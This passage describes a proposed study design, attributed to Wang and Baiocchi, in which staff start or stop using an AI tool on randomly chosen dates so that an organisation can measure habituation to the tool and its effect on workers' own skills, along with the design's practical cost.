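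An organisation can measure these changes if it plans for this when introducing an AI tool. Wang and Baiocchi propose that some people use the tool throughout, some never use it, and others start or stop at different, randomly chosen dates. Comparing long-standing users with first-time users on the same date shows the effect of getting used to the tool. Comparing people who have just lost the tool with people who never had it shows whether using it changed people's own skills. The design requires some staff to work without the tool for months, which a company trying to double its output quickly may not accept.
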